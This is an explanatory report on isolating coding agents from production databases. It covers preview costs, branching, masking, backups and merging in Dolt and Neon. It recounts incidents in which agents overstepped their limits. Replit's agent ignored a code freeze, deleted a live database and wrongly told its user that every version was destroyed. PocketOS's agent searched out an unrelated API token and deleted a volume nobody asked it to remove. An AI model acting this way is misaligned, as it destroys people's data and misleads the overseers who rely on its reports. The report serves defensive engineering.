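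InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026) puts Inspect's share of Ramp's merged pull requests at about 30% in January, and Workman puts it at about half in February. Linear's undated *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs* gives the highest figure, 75%. Workman works for Modal, which supplies the sandboxes, and Linear supplies Ramp's planning software, so both have a reason to present Inspect as a success. Workman also describes the pull requests sometimes as ones Inspect "writes" and sometimes as ones it started, which a person may have finished.

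These figures are good evidence that agents can do routine work in such environments at scale, but weak evidence about quality, because a corrected typo counts as much as a new payment system. Neither company compares production faults with and without the prepared environments, so their accounts don't show whether a running copy catches more mistakes than code review and ordinary tests would. That question is more pressing now that, as Linear reports, code review is Ramp's bottleneck.

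### What a preview costs

The database for one preview is cheap. Neon's *What are the best ways to give preview deployments on Vercel* estimates about $0.21 for a pull request with eight hours of activity on the smallest compute size. On Amazon's database service, the usual method is to restore a backup onto a new server for each pull request, and Amazon charges for that server as long as it runs.

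Deleting database branches late can cost far more than the compute. Suppose the shop's agents open 40 pull requests a week. At $0.21 each, compute costs about $36 a month. If every branch lasts three days, about 17 exist at a time. That is 7 more than Neon's Launch plan includes, and the extra ones cost about $10 a month. If every branch lasts six months, as with Vercel's default, there will eventually be about 1,040. At $1.50 per extra branch, they cost about $1,545 a month, almost all of it for pull requests closed long ago.

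Previews also count towards Neon's limit of 20 active computes, so if an agent opens 25 pull requests at once, at least five previews can't connect to their databases. An agent that doesn't recognise the error may change code that was already correct.

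## Replit before and after its agent deleted a production database

By July 2025, Replit could branch a customer's database to preview or restore an old version of an app, but its agent worked on the same database as the app's real users instead of in a branch. That month, the agent deleted live data belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders.

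### The freeze and the deletion

Lemkin was "vibe coding", describing the software he wanted and letting the agent write it. He had blogged about the experience on July 12, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Although he had told the agent to freeze all changes, he found on the ninth day that it had deleted his company's live database, Tom's Hardware reported. SaaStr says his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

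The freeze was only a message in a conversation, so the agent could still write to the database. SaaStr says a real freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be as unreliable as anything else it writes.

The agent was wrong about recovery. It told Lemkin that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. On July 18, in a post that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin's own post, which credits the rollback, is the most direct evidence.

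SaaStr describes the false claim as part of an attempt to conceal the deletion. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, explained instead that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", as TechTarget reported. Missing documents could explain why the agent didn't know about rollback, but not why it said it had destroyed every version, which it seems to have made up. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide, which was public at the time, said a rollback also discarded "any database changes".

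On July 20, Masad wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible". According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would investigate what had happened.

### Why development and production shared a database

Until that month, Replit apps used a single database for development and live customer data, according to a company announcement quoted by PulseAugur. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a December 2025 engineering post, that this made changes simpler. If the agent added `preferred_language` to the shop's customer table, the live app had the column at once. Many of Replit's users have never heard of a migration, and with no second database to update, they didn't have to run one.

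Using one database for both the preview and the live app is harmless until the first customers sign up, and the developer may not notice when it becomes dangerous. SaaStr says it never thought the two would share a database. In the forum thread *Development Database?*, a user was alarmed to find that Replit had labeled a database full of real customers' data "Development Database".

Users could separate their development and production databases by hand. In *Multiple Databases?*, a user reports that Replit's support team told them to create a second project for production and move the code there with Git. This workaround only helps users who already know they need separate databases.

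Replit was already testing the separate databases when its agent deleted the production database. A reply in *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game* links to a July 2 post about the test. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* presents the separate databases as a response to the incident. The incident may have made Replit release them sooner.

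### What App History could and couldn't do

Replit launched App History, the feature that restored code and data together, in May 2025, about two months before the deletion. Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, describes what happened when a user previewed a checkpoint from three days earlier:

1. Replit asked Neon, which hosted the database, for a branch starting at the checkpoint's exact time.
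2. Neon started a temporary database server for the branch.
3. Replit loaded the matching git commit, along with what the agent had known at that moment, and built the app in a temporary environment connected to the branch.

The user could then explore the old version without affecting the current one. If they chose to restore it, Replit replaced the current database with the branch. Neon typically kept up to seven days of history for this.

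Lemkin got his data back with a rollback, but a rollback is a poor substitute for keeping the agent away from live data. A deletion affects customers until somebody reverses it, and Lemkin might never have tried the rollback if he had believed the agent. Giving the agent a separate database would have protected his live data even if he knew nothing about backups.

Sharing a database also makes changes harder to undo. Suppose the shop's agent starts redesigning the product pages at two o'clock, and by five the developer dislikes the result. If the developer rolls back both the code and the shared database, every order since two o'clock disappears. If they roll back only the code, the old version may not match the new tables. Lemkin probably lost little this way, because a directory of executives changes more slowly than a shop's orders. With separate databases, the developer could abandon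 the redesign without affecting any orders.

Undo is still necessary with separation, because the agent can delete the development database, which may contain days of work. Losing that work is much less serious than losing the orders, though, and this difference matters when somebody proposes wider permissions for agents because their actions can be undone.

### The redesign

*Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* (December 2025) describes a system of instant file-system forks, versioned databases and isolated sandboxes. Replit first planned the system for professional developers and teams, then realised while building its agent in 2024 that agents could use it too. Copy-on-write makes instant forks practical. An agent can try something in a fork, and Replit can discard the fork if the attempt fails.

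Replit also writes that it discovered early in the agent's development that direct access to a database was risky, because the agent might irreversibly drop or alter it. So Replit knew about this kind of accident well before July 2025. In its May 2025 announcement of App History, Replit said it was sandboxing the agent at the operating-system level to keep it from accidentally erasing key files, but the live database had no such protection until Replit separated it.

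Each checkpoint creates a git commit of the code. Commits are safest when the agent can't delete every copy, and connecting a project to GitHub gives the user a copy outside Replit.

The databases are now separate too. This is how Replit's *Development and production databases* and its recovery pages describe the two:

| | Development database | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| Used by | The editor and the agent | The published app |
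| What the agent can do | Read and change it | Read a copy of it |
| What a person can do | Change it | Change it after turning on editing |
| How to undo a change | Return to a checkpoint | Restore to a chosen time |
| How far back | Any checkpoint the agent created | 7 or 28 days, depending on the plan |

The agent reads production data through a read replica, a copy that is continually updated from the live database and that the agent cannot change. It can use the replica to find out why Marie's order failed, but it can also see her phone number.

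The restriction covers only databases that Replit manages. It doesn't apply to the shop's customer records if the shop keeps them in a Supabase database and stores that database's password in the project's settings.

Replit also added Plan Mode, which lets the user discuss changes with the agent without the agent making any. This is closer to a code freeze than Lemkin's all-caps instructions were, but SaaStr doubts that it enforces one. The user still has to leave Plan Mode before the agent can make changes.

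Moving old apps to the new design took much longer than announcing it. In 2026, some apps copied from other apps were still connected to the original's database. Replit shut those shared databases down on June 8, 2026, nearly eleven months after the agent's deletion. Replit's *Fix a published app using a shared database* warned owners that they could permanently lose data if they didn't move in time. Replit's current instructions tell users how to check whether development and production share a database.

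### Recovering data now

After returning the development version to a checkpoint, the user can roll forward again, but only until they make a new change.

The agent creates checkpoints when it finishes a feature or reaches a milestone, after testing a change, and before it tries to fix a critical problem. Replit doesn't say that the agent also creates one before a risky database command. If the agent spends an hour loading sample customers and then wipes the table, the latest checkpoint may predate that work.

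In production, the user can restore the database to any moment within the plan's history. The Core plan keeps seven days, which is short for damage that nobody notices right away. Suppose a faulty update clears the tax numbers of the shop's business customers, and the accountant notices three weeks later when preparing the monthly invoices. The shop could still recover them on a Pro or Teams plan, but on Core the history from before the update would be gone. Downgrading from Pro to Core also cuts the history to seven days.

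When a whole production database is deleted, Replit keeps it for seven days, and the owner has to ask the support team to restore it.

Replit's *Data recovery* warns that restoring the production database doesn't roll back the app's code, or vice versa. App History had restored both in one step. This is harder with separate development and production databases, because live data changes independently of the code, and developers usually don't want to lose recent orders when they return to an earlier version of the app.

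If the shop has just renamed the `phone` column to `mobile` and rolls back only the code or only the database, the code uses a column name that the database doesn't have, and every page that shows a phone number fails.

These failures are at least easy to notice, but Landgraf and Soto (2025), in *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots*, also warn about mismatched data, which may not produce an error. Suppose the old code saved Marie's language as "French", while the new code saves it as "fr" and understands both. If the shop restores the old code but keeps the data, Marie still gets her emails. A customer who signed up yesterday has "fr", which the old code doesn't recognise, so they get no confirmation. Restoring the data too would fix this, but it would also delete that customer's account and order, while the payment company would still have the charge.

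### How a dropped column reaches production

The agent can't change the production database directly, but publishing applies its structural changes there. Suppose the developer asks it to tidy up the customer table:

1. The agent finds a column called `delivery_notes`. The development database has ten sample customers, and none of them has a note. The agent removes the column and the code that displayed it.
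2. The developer clicks "Publish". A program called drizzle-kit compares the structures of the two databases and finds that production has a column that development lacks. It writes the command that would make them match:

```
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN delivery_notes;
```

3. Replit tests the command on a temporary Neon branch of production.
4. The publishing page warns that the change could remove data.
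5. The developer can open a preview of the new app, running on the migrated copy.
6. The developer approves, and Replit runs the command on production. Every real customer's delivery note is gone.

The test in step 3 is good at catching changes that fail, such as adding a required column to a table that already has rows. But dropping a column succeeds, so the test passes. The preview probably looks fine too, because the new code no longer uses the notes. Only the warning in step 4 can then keep the agent's change from reaching the live data, and it works only if the developer reads and understands it. Replit's introduction to the engineering post describes a user who may not know what a database migration is.

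The developer could still restore production to the minute before publishing. Replit recommends restoring the database, rolling back the app to the matching checkpoint and publishing again. But a rollback leaves the development database unchanged unless the developer selects "Database". If they forget, development still has no `delivery_notes` column, and Replit will probably propose dropping it from production again when they publish.

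The same comparison makes renaming a column risky. drizzle-kit compares only the two finished structures, not the steps between them, so a rename looks like one column deleted and another added. Replit asks the user whether the column was renamed. If the user doesn't confirm the rename, Replit drops the old column with all its data and creates an empty one.

In *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer*, a user reports a warning that publishing would drop the `idempotency_key` column from three tables. The column prevented duplicate transactions, and the user says it still existed in development. They blamed an outdated record of the database structure in Replit's publishing system, though that may not be the cause. The warning worked, because the user saw the problem and didn't publish. But by then they had been waiting nine days for support and couldn't safely release anything.

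Publishing doesn't copy row changes from development to production. If an agent repeated the July deletion today by emptying the tables in development, the next publication would leave the live rows unchanged. If it deleted the tables themselves, Replit would propose deleting them in production too.

Publishing also doesn't copy triggers, which are small programs that the database runs when a row changes. Suppose the agent writes a trigger that reduces the stock count after each sale. It works in development, but in production the count never falls, and the shop keeps selling teapots after they run out. The developer could catch this in the preview, but only by placing an order and then checking the stock.

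### Users who wanted the shared database back

Some users found the new arrangement worse. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepts the reasons for separating the databases but calls the separation "a little annoying" for an app that changes constantly, and asks how to go back. In *Database Sync after deployment*, another user thought they had added starting data to the production database, then found it missing because publishing had copied the structure without the rows.

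In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who says they have worked with databases since 1989 makes a more technical complaint. They wanted to restrict a text column to a fixed list of values. Normally they would write one script to clean up the existing values and change the column. The shop would need such a script if its language column contained "French", "français" and "FR". Publishing alters only the database's structure, and the user expected this to break their data. With the current safeguards, the test on a copy would more likely fail and stop the change. The data would survive, but somebody would have to correct the live rows by hand before publishing again.

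Another user in that thread had 84 tables in development and 71 in production. They wanted their own migration scripts to add the missing 13 and had set Replit to ignore database changes, but the publishing page still showed a prompt about how to handle those changes. They didn't know whether clicking "Submit" would alter production. Replit and the scripts could both have tried to create the same tables.

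The agent can confuse the databases too. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user describes months of reminding it that development and production were separate. It kept assuming they were the same, so it wrote data to development that would never reach the live app. This wastes time, but it is much less harmful than the mistake in July, when the agent deleted data from production.

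Most of these users need to refresh the development database from production and to copy chosen rows from development to production. Giving the agent access to the live database again would solve this, but the agent could then delete production data, as it did Lemkin's. One reply in the thread about synchronisation nevertheless suggests pointing the published app at the development database. Another recommends having the agent write a script that pushes development data to production, and says this works with Neon. The script would need the production database's address and password, and an agent that could run it could change live data despite Replit's restriction.

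Replit's own copying option carries a different risk. When publishing, a user can choose to set up the production database with the current development data. This is useful for a new app, but Replit warns that if the app already has customers, the copy overwrites the existing production data. A shop owner who only wanted the two databases to match could replace a year of orders with sample data.

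## The PocketOS deletion: production credentials and data within an agent's reach

In April 2026, an AI agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the production system, but it could delete the database because a file it had access to contained a key to the company's hosting account.

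### Nine seconds

Jer Crane, the founder, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company was Railway. According to Crane, this happened on the afternoon of Friday, April 24:

1. During a routine task in staging, the agent found that a credential didn't match.
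2. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, which is Railway's name for a disk that holds a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed an API token, a string that identifies a program to Railway much as a password identifies a person. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway the token and one instruction, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID.
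5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID. If they did, and the agent's account can be trusted, one request could have removed the data from both. The agent had also been given rules against destructive commands, but these were only text in its prompt, like the code freeze on Replit.

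### What the token allowed

Some of the news coverage is unreliable. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes Cursor as Railway's own editor, and *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) says the agent deleted the company's code. The founder and the hosting company agree on the main facts: the token was genuine, it was in a file at PocketOS, and it gave access to far more than its purpose required.

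Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to a service. He says he had no idea it could also delete volumes. He also says Railway's tokens can't be restricted, so each one is "effectively root", with full permissions.

Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a login system that lets users choose what to share. According to Railway's *Public API*, the project token covers a single environment. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind.

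Crane was wrong that narrower tokens didn't exist, but he had a point, because the three kinds of token differ in which systems they cover and none is limited to changing domains. If the domains belonged to production, PocketOS would have needed a token that covered production, where the database was. A token for staging alone would have protected the database but couldn't have changed those domains.

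Railway also made it easy to accidentally create an account token, the broadest kind. As jjao explains in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a user gets one by leaving the "Workspace" field blank. Abdelwahab concedes that the form didn't make the choice obvious.

### Backups that looked lost

Railway's dashboard delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told Leib that the agent had used an old endpoint without the delay. Railway has since added the delay to that endpoint.

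The backups seemed to have gone as well. Crane quotes a line in Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy he could recover was three months old. He restored it, but when people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of these customers. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. A rollback can't undo payments and emails, which helped with rebuilding the bookings, but the payment company also went on billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database.

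Railway had copies of the data. Abdelwahab says the company keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the agent's request only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

Both sides say the restore took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact. But Crane had posted publicly to Railway within ten minutes, and more than 30 hours after the deletion he still didn't know whether recovery was possible. A backup that the customer can't see or restore is much less useful in an emergency. By Sunday, the old database probably held new PocketOS bookings, and somebody had to combine them with the recovered data.

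### Keys inside the copy

A copy isolates an agent only if nothing inside it gives the agent access to the original. The token would have worked on production no matter how closely PocketOS's staging environment matched it.

An agent can reach a production database without searching for credentials. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent in a git worktree that got the production database's address from a `.env` file. Without that file, the same command would have gone to a local database and done no damage. Wisp had limited its automated release system to two safe database commands, but the agent ran in a separate session without that limit.

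The shop's production credentials could get into an agent's copy in several ways:

| Where they are | How they get there |
|---|---|
| Configuration file | A set-up script copies `.env` into each new worktree |
| Environment variables | The agent's shell inherits them from the terminal where the developer started it |
| Shell history | The developer once typed a token into a command, and the shell saved the line |
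| Git history | Somebody committed a password and deleted it later, but the old commit still has it |
| Saved memory | A snapshot of a running web server includes the password the server loaded when it started |
| The database | A settings table holds the email provider's key, and the branch copies the table |

Searching for `.env` files would find only one of these. If a credential has already spread, it's safer to replace and revoke it, which makes every copy useless.

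Railway now advises customers to choose the narrowest token that does the job. For the shop's agent, that would be a token for staging only. The developer could keep the token for production domains on another machine.

If a token is short-lived, an agent that finds it in an old file probably can't use it. The sample access token in Railway's *Login and tokens* lasts one hour, which is still long enough for a nine-second deletion if the agent has a fresh token. According to Railway's *Scopes and user consent*, applications can also request a refresh token and use it to get new access tokens after the first one expires. If the developer saves the refresh token in the same file, the agent has long-term access again.

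**A proxy** is a program outside the sandbox that holds the secret and passes on the agent's requests. To add a domain, for example, the agent sends the proxy a request without a token. The proxy checks that the operation is on a list of permitted ones, adds the token and forwards the request to Railway. The agent won't find the token even if it searches every file in the sandbox.

A proxy that hides the token also has to limit which operations it forwards, because one that forwarded everything would still have let PocketOS's agent delete the volume. Railway's API uses the same address for every operation, so the proxy has to read the instruction inside each request. The sandbox also has to block direct connections to Railway, or the agent can bypass the proxy with any other token it finds.

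Railway's connector for AI tools uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk and offers a fixed set of operations. But if an old token were still on the disk, an agent with the connector could use it to write its own request to the API, as PocketOS's agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that the connector makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

### The production database in the wrong field

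PocketOS never meant to give its agent access to production, but in another incident a developer intentionally connected Claude Opus 5 to a personal website's live database and let it run commands and fix the database's structure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to July 28, 2026.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that writes and runs database migrations. Some Prisma commands need a shadow database, a scratch database where Prisma replays the project's migrations to work out the resulting structure. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of each run without asking for confirmation. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the production database set as the shadow database.

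Prisma emptied the database and began rebuilding the tables from outdated migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables. Two of them, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The site lost its users, its reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The developer had only partial backups, but recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

A connection string contains everything a program needs to open a database. The shop might have these two:

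```
DATABASE_URL=postgresql://shop:PASSWORD@db-1/shop
SHADOW_DATABASE_URL=postgresql://shop:PASSWORD@db-2/shop
```

Each string gives a username, a password, a server and a database name. Nothing to the right of the equals sign marks `db-1` as production. Only the variable's name does, and the name is lost when somebody passes the value to a command:

```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url "$DATABASE_URL"
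```

Prisma now treats `db-1` as the scratch database. The password is correct and the account has permission to drop tables, so PostgreSQL carries out the commands.

A developer who reviews commands might well approve this one, because "diff" sounds like it only compares things. Prisma had already added a guard for AI agents, but Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes it as asking for confirmation before a different command, `prisma migrate reset`.

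Madden (2026), who writes for Prisma, cites a similar case in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables because `.env` pointed at production. Madden argues that warnings don't stop agents, partly because the error message often names the option that overrides the warning.

Prisma 8 no longer needs a shadow database, which removes the cause of the July accident. It also stores a marker in each database recording the version of its structure, and refuses to run a migration that starts from a different version. This won't stop every migration that goes to the wrong database, although Madden says it does. If the shop's development and production databases are both at version 12, and the connection string points at production by mistake, the agent's migration from 12 to 13 will match the marker and run on production.

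Separate logins are more reliable. If the agent's account exists only on `db-2`, using the wrong server name produces an error instead of an emptied database. The shop can also set the production server to refuse connections from developers' machines. Neither measure would have been enough for PocketOS, because its agent deleted the disk through the hosting company without logging in to the database.

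### The television edit and the backup that failed

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, about five weeks before its premiere. Its sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, put the loss at many hundreds of days' work. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown.

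TV4 then investigated and found that human error caused the deletion and no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). This finding is better evidence than the unnamed sources' claims, although TV4 commissioned the show and isn't neutral. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* mentions an agent in its headline but reports TV4's finding in the text. The case shouldn't count as an agent incident unless new evidence appears.

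The damage would have been the same either way, because the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could assemble the season again, but TV4 had to postpone the premiere to 2027.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. Madden mentions an agent that deleted a database on Amazon's hosting service along with its snapshots. PocketOS's token covered the whole Railway account, so the agent might have been able to delete a second copy in another Railway project. The shop should therefore keep at least one copy with a different company, under a login that isn't stored on any machine the agent uses. The program that makes the backups should be able to add new ones but not delete old ones.

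Somebody also has to restore one regularly, because a backup program can report success every night while saving an empty file. Once a month, for example, the shop could:

1. assume that its whole hosting account has gone;
2. restore the latest backup onto an empty server at another company;
3. compare the number of customers and the date of the newest order with production;
4. start the shop's software on the restored data and place a test order;
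5. write down how long it all took.

The first step of a restore test matters most. PocketOS would have found recent backups if it had started in Railway's dashboard, but if it had started without the Railway account, it would have learned that its newest usable copy was three months old. At the production company, an editor could have tried to open a restored episode on a different machine.

### Customers' records in the copy

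A database branch without credentials can still contain every customer's name, address and phone number. An agent that uses a hosted model sends what it reads to the model's provider. If the shop's agent lists ten customers to see how phone numbers are formatted, the provider receives those ten rows. The three common ways to avoid this all make the branch's data less realistic.

The shop can copy only the structure of its tables, without any rows. PostgreSQL's export program does this with the `--schema-only` option. This is the safest choice, but many faulty migrations, such as one that adds a required column without a default, succeed on an empty table. The agent also can't tell whether a query will be slow.

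With **masking**, the shop copies the rows and replaces the personal details, so Marie becomes "Customer 4127" with an invented phone number. The copy keeps the real number of customers and each customer's links to their orders. The replacement has to be consistent. If an email address appears in both the customer and newsletter tables, it needs the same invented address in each, or the agent will see a fault that production doesn't have.

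Masking also removes the oddities that break software. Some real phone numbers contain spaces, brackets or "ask for Paul", while the invented ones probably all have the same format. Whether to mask the delivery country is harder to decide, because the agent needs it to guess languages but it may identify the shop's only customer in Iceland. Free text is even harder to handle, since a delivery note might name a neighbour or mention an illness. If the shop lists the columns to mask by name, it also has to update the list whenever somebody adds a column.

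It's also safer for the shop to load masked rows into a separate database and branch from that than to branch production and mask the branch afterward. Masking afterward can leave the real values in the branch's history, and an agent with permission to create branches might be able to start one from the minute before the masking. The separate database takes some extra storage because the masked tables can't share data with production, but the shop needs only one masked copy, however many branches the agents create.

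With synthetic data, a program invents all the rows. It can easily make ten million customers, which is useful for finding slow queries. But a rule-based program produces only the unusual cases its author thought of. A statistical model trained on the real rows can reproduce more of their patterns, but it can also reproduce a rare customer almost exactly, so the shop has to check its output against the real rows.

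The shop could combine these methods by having the agent work on synthetic or masked data, then having a separate system test the finished migration on a full copy that the agent can't read. Prisma plans a service like this. Madden says it would duplicate the production database, try the migration on the duplicate and report the result, without ever giving the agent the database's password. The error messages would still need filtering because they can reveal data from the copy. For example, when PostgreSQL rejects a duplicate email address, it normally prints the address.

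### Marie asks the shop to delete her data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. The company normally has a month to respond. Masked data still counts as personal if somebody can link it back to a person, for example with a table that matches "Customer 4127" to Marie.

Suppose Marie asks the shop in June to delete her data. The shop deletes her row from production, but her record is still in a preview branch from March, two snapshots of an agent's machine and the nightly backups. Few companies could list all the copies their agents have made.

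Britain's data protection regulator accepts that a company may keep erased data in a backup until it overwrites the data, provided it doesn't use the data for anything else. That seems reasonable for an untouched backup, but it's harder to apply to a database branch where an agent is querying Marie's orders.

Restoring a backup also brings back customer records that were erased after the backup was made. If an agent damages the customer table in July and the shop restores a backup from May, Marie's erased record returns and she may get the next newsletter. The shop needs to keep a list of erased customer numbers outside the database and repeat those deletions after every restore, before it reconnects the email worker.

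Automatic expiry solves much of the rest. The shop could delete branches after a week and backups after 35 days, which would remove Marie's last copy in July without anyone having to find it. But damage that nobody noticed for 36 days would be permanent. With a 35-day limit, PocketOS wouldn't have had the three-month-old backup it used that Saturday.

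## Bringing a branch back into a database that has changed: Dolt and Neon compared

If an agent has changed data in a database branch, such as the 40,000 corrected addresses, and production has also changed since the branch was created, the shop has two versions to combine. Dolt can merge them, but Neon can't, so Neon's customers normally discard the branch's data and rerun the agent's migration on production.

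### Three versions of the stock

Merging data works much like merging files in Git. A three-way merge compares the branch and the live database with the base, the state both started from, and applies the changes from both sides. If both sides changed the same value differently, the merge reports a conflict. Without the base, a comparison would show that two rows differ but not which side changed.

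Suppose the shop has 10 teapots when the branch begins. In the branch, the agent works through a backlog of real telephone orders and sells 3. Meanwhile, customers on the website buy 4.

| Version | Teapots in stock |
|---|---|
| Base | 10 |
| Branch | 7 |
| Live | 6 |

The shop actually has 3 teapots left, and no rule for choosing between 7 and 6 will produce that number. The merge has to add up the changes instead:

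10 + (7 − 10) + (6 − 10) = 3

Suppose a shop has 10 teapots in stock, and the branch and the main database each record the sale of 4. Both versions then read 6. Under the rules in DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020), identical changes don't conflict, so the merged table shows 6 teapots without a warning when the shop has 2. If the two sides had sold different numbers, an ordinary merge would at least have reported a conflict.

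Adding up the changes gives the wrong result for some numbers. If two people correct a price from £30 to £25, the new price should be £25, not £20. If the agent's 3 sales were only tests, the shop still has 6 teapots. Somebody who knows the business has to decide what a change in each column means.

The shop could instead store every sale as its own row and calculate the stock from those rows. A merge would then keep the sales from both sides. But if the branch recorded 6 teapot sales and the website recorded 8, the shop would have sold 14 teapots, 4 more than it had.

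### A merge with no conflicts and no doctor

*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) gives an example of two changes that are each valid but together break a rule. A hospital must always have at least one doctor on call, and Alice and Bob are both on call. Suppose an agent working in a branch sees that Bob is on call and takes Alice off. Meanwhile, a manager working in the live database sees that Alice is on call and takes Bob off. The changes affect different rows, so a three-way merge applies both without a conflict, leaving nobody on call.

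This can happen without branches, when two transactions overlap, and database researchers call it write skew. PostgreSQL's strictest setting, SERIALIZABLE, would cancel one of the transactions. It can't do that when one transaction runs on a branch and the other on the live database, because neither database has a record of what the other's users read.

According to *Aurora DSQL* (2026), which describes an Amazon database, few customers of Amazon's Aurora choose the SERIALIZABLE isolation level for production. Running without it may be a reasonable risk when transactions overlap for a fraction of a second, but a branch can overlap with live changes for a week.

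A clean merge therefore doesn't show that the combined data is valid. Gou and colleagues, whose MatrixOne database also does three-way merges, list this as an open problem.

### How Dolt merges rows

Dolt merges a table in five steps:

1. It follows both histories back to the nearest commit they share and uses that as the base.
2. It lists the rows that each side has changed since then and matches them by primary key, the column that identifies a row, such as a customer number.
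3. If only one side changed a row, it takes that side's version.
4. If both sides made the same change, it keeps the change once.
5. If they changed the same row differently, it compares the columns. It combines changes to different columns, but reports a conflict if both sides changed the same column to different values, or if one side deleted the row.

If the agent sets Marie's language while she changes her address, Dolt keeps both changes, whereas MatrixOne compares whole rows and would report a conflict. Keeping both changes saves work but can combine values that don't belong together. Suppose Marie moves house and updates her street and town but forgets the postcode, while the agent corrects the postcode of her old address. The merged row then has her new street and town with a postcode from her old town. DoltHub accepts that whole-row conflicts suit some tables better.

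Dolt puts conflicts in a separate table that holds the base value, the current branch's value ("ours") and the incoming value ("theirs") for every column. A person or an agent can correct the rows there with ordinary SQL. If the shop merges the agent's branch into the live one, these commands resolve the stock conflict:

```
UPDATE dolt_conflicts_products
SET our_stock = our_stock + their_stock - base_stock;
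DELETE FROM dolt_conflicts_products;
```

The first command sets the stock to 6 + 7 − 10 = 3. The second marks the conflicts as resolved. By default, Dolt won't commit the merge until the conflict table is empty.

Dolt also checks some of the database's own rules. If the branch adds an order for a customer the live shop has deleted, the order points to a missing row. DoltHub's *Merges* explains that Dolt reports such broken references and duplicates in columns that must be unique. The hospital's rule concerns neither references nor uniqueness, so Dolt wouldn't report the missing doctor.

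Conflicts in a table's structure need more care. If both sides change a column to incompatible types, Dolt lets the user choose "ours" or "theirs", but the chosen version replaces the whole table, including its rows. A shop that chose the branch's customer table to get its new column type would lose every customer who had signed up since the branch began. The missing rows would still be in Dolt's history, but someone would have to notice they were gone.

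### Rerunning the work with Neon

Neon deliberately doesn't merge branches that have diverged. Its *Promote from dev to prod without conflict* calls such merges "unsafe and ambiguous", and the stock and doctor examples support that view. Rerunning the migration on production repeats the agent's operation instead of merging its results.

If the agent's work is a script, rerunning it on production is often better than merging the branch. Suppose 300 customers sign up while the agent fills in customers' languages on its branch. Rerunning the script would fill in the new customers' languages too. A merge would leave them blank, because the branch never contained those customers.

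The agent can also express the telephone sale as an operation:

```
UPDATE products SET stock = stock - 3
WHERE name = 'teapot' AND stock >= 3;
```

This command changes 6 to 3 on the live database. If the shop has fewer than 3 teapots, the command changes nothing and the agent can report the problem.

Rerunning is much less useful if the agent corrected 40,000 addresses by reading customers' messages. A second run would have to repeat all 40,000 judgements and might give different answers.

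For work like this, Neon's *Move changes from a branch to production* describes ways to copy rows by hand. One uses `postgres_fdw`, an extension that lets one PostgreSQL database query another. If a row already exists in the live database, Neon's sample command overwrites it with the branch's version, so it could replace an address a customer updated an hour ago.

The shop can prevent this by creating a second branch at the same starting point and leaving it untouched as the base. If production can query both branches, this command copies an address only if the live one hasn't changed since:

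```
UPDATE customers AS live
SET address = branch.address
FROM branch_data.customers AS branch
JOIN base_data.customers AS base ON base.id = branch.id
WHERE live.id = branch.id
  AND live.address = base.address;
```

This is a three-way merge of one column that keeps the customer's version when there is a conflict. The shop would have to write and test something similar for every column it wanted to copy, whereas Dolt would merge the columns automatically.

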